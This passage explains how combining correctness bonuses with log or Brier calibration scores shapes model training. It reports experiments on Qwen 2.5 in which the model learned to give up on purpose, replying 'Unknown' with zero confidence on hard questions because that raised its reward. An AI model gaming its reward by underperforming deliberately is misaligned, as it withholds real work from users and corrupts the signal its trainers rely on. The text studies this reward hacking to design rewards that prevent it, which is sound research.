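Suppose a developer wants both correct answers and honest confidence, and adds one point for correctness to the log score. If c is the stated confidence, the reward is

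1 + ln c for a correct answer

ln(1 − c) for a wrong one

A model with probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of c = p, because the log score is proper and the extra point for a correct answer does not depend on c. Its expected reward is then p minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193. If the model instead deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence close to zero, its reward is close to ln 1 = 0, which is higher than the expected reward for an honest attempt at p = 0.5.

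The model breaks even when p equals the entropy, at about 65%. On harder questions, giving up has a higher expected reward. The log score still elicits honest confidence, since a wrong answer given with almost no confidence is perfectly calibrated. But here the model can make the outcome more predictable, as the forecaster could in the bank example.

The corresponding Brier reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. The expected reward from an honest attempt is

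p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is never negative and rises with p, so it always pays to try and to try harder. The table compares these rewards with a third, the hybrid, which is explained below. Giving up earns about 0 under all three.

| Chance of being right | Log score plus 1 | Brier score plus 1 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.225 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 30% | −0.311 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 50% | −0.193 | 0.250 | 0.153 |
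| 65% | 0.003 | 0.423 | 0.283 |
| 90% | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.670 |

The Brier reward discourages giving up only if the bonus for a correct answer is large enough. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, where p is the chance of being right, and the model scores better by giving up whenever p is below 50%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) proposed the Brier reward with equal weights in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani's team proved that this reward encourages both correct answers and honest confidence, and was apparently the first to successfully train a model for both reasoning and calibration. Damani's team also experimented with rewards that a model could hack, but found no concrete evidence of hacking in practical datasets.

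### Log-based rewards that close the gap

No fixed bonus makes the unlimited log score safe. If the bonus is B, the slope of the expected reward from an honest attempt is

B + ln[p/(1 − p)]

which falls below zero when p is small enough. With a bonus of 1, this happens below 27%, so a model that improved from 10% to 20% on some type of question would earn less for it.

One fix is to clip the stated confidence at a floor ε and make the bonus at least ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. For a floor of 0.001, the bonus must be at least 6.9 points. Tan and colleagues tested an equivalent approach that keeps the bonus at 1 and shrinks the log score to 19% of its size. Trying harder then raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 1 in 203, and clipping confidence at that level removes the remaining incentive to give up. The drawback is a weaker penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward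 for being right.

Another repair changes the shape of the score. Tan and colleagues build on a framework by Kalai and colleagues that imagines a quiz with a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering pays only if the chance of being right is above t. Now suppose the model states a confidence c and takes the quiz at every threshold, answering wherever t is below c. If threshold t has weight w(t), the total reward is

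∫ w(t) dt, for t from 0 to c, if the answer is correct

−∫ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt, for t from 0 to c, if it is wrong

Wrong answers score at most zero, but the expected score of an honest attempt is never negative, so giving up has no advantage. This uses the same technique as summing decision losses over thresholds.

A weight of 2(1 − t) gives the Brier reward. Equal weight on every threshold gives the hybrid in the table, with a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The log score would need a weight of 1/t, which grows so fast near zero that the total weight is infinite, so no finite bonus can fix the log score. The hybrid keeps the unlimited penalty for a wrong answer given with near certainty, but drops the unlimited penalty for having almost no confidence in a correct answer, which is seldom the dangerous error.

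### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5, a model with three billion parameters. Besides BigMath, they used DeepMath-103K, a harder set of mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, a set of questions about several supplied texts. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two of the texts at random, which made some questions much harder. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on the hardest group of questions in each set.

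| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Log score plus 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Double Brier score plus 1 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Log score at 19% plus 1 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Brier score plus 1 | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

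When the reward was the full log score plus 1, accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell to almost zero. In some cases, the model learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Rewarding the log or Brier score without a bonus for correctness had the same effect on every dataset.

The results on the modified HotpotQA suggest that the model gave up selectively. Compared with the correctness-only reward, the log score plus 1 reduced accuracy by 68% on the easiest questions and by 90% on the hardest. The double Brier score reduced it by 16% and 54%. Both results match the theory that giving up raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 65% under the log score plus 1, and below 50% under the double Brier score.

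The theory does not predict how much reward hacking will occur. The log score plus 1 barely affected accuracy on the original HotpotQA and did only moderate harm on the hardest BigMath questions, even though the model initially answered just a third of those correctly. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that never fails on purpose will not learn that this raises its reward. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking appears, and a developer who sees none on one dataset cannot assume that the reward is safe on another.

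The rewards designed to prevent hacking mostly kept accuracy close to the correctness-only level. But with the hybrid on DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell from 53% to 33% on the easiest questions and also fell on the hardest. Giving up earns nothing extra under the hybrid, so it is more likely that this reward was harder for the model to learn from. The log score at 19% did not cause a similar drop on the same problems, which makes it the more promising log-based fix in these experiments, at least for a model of this size.
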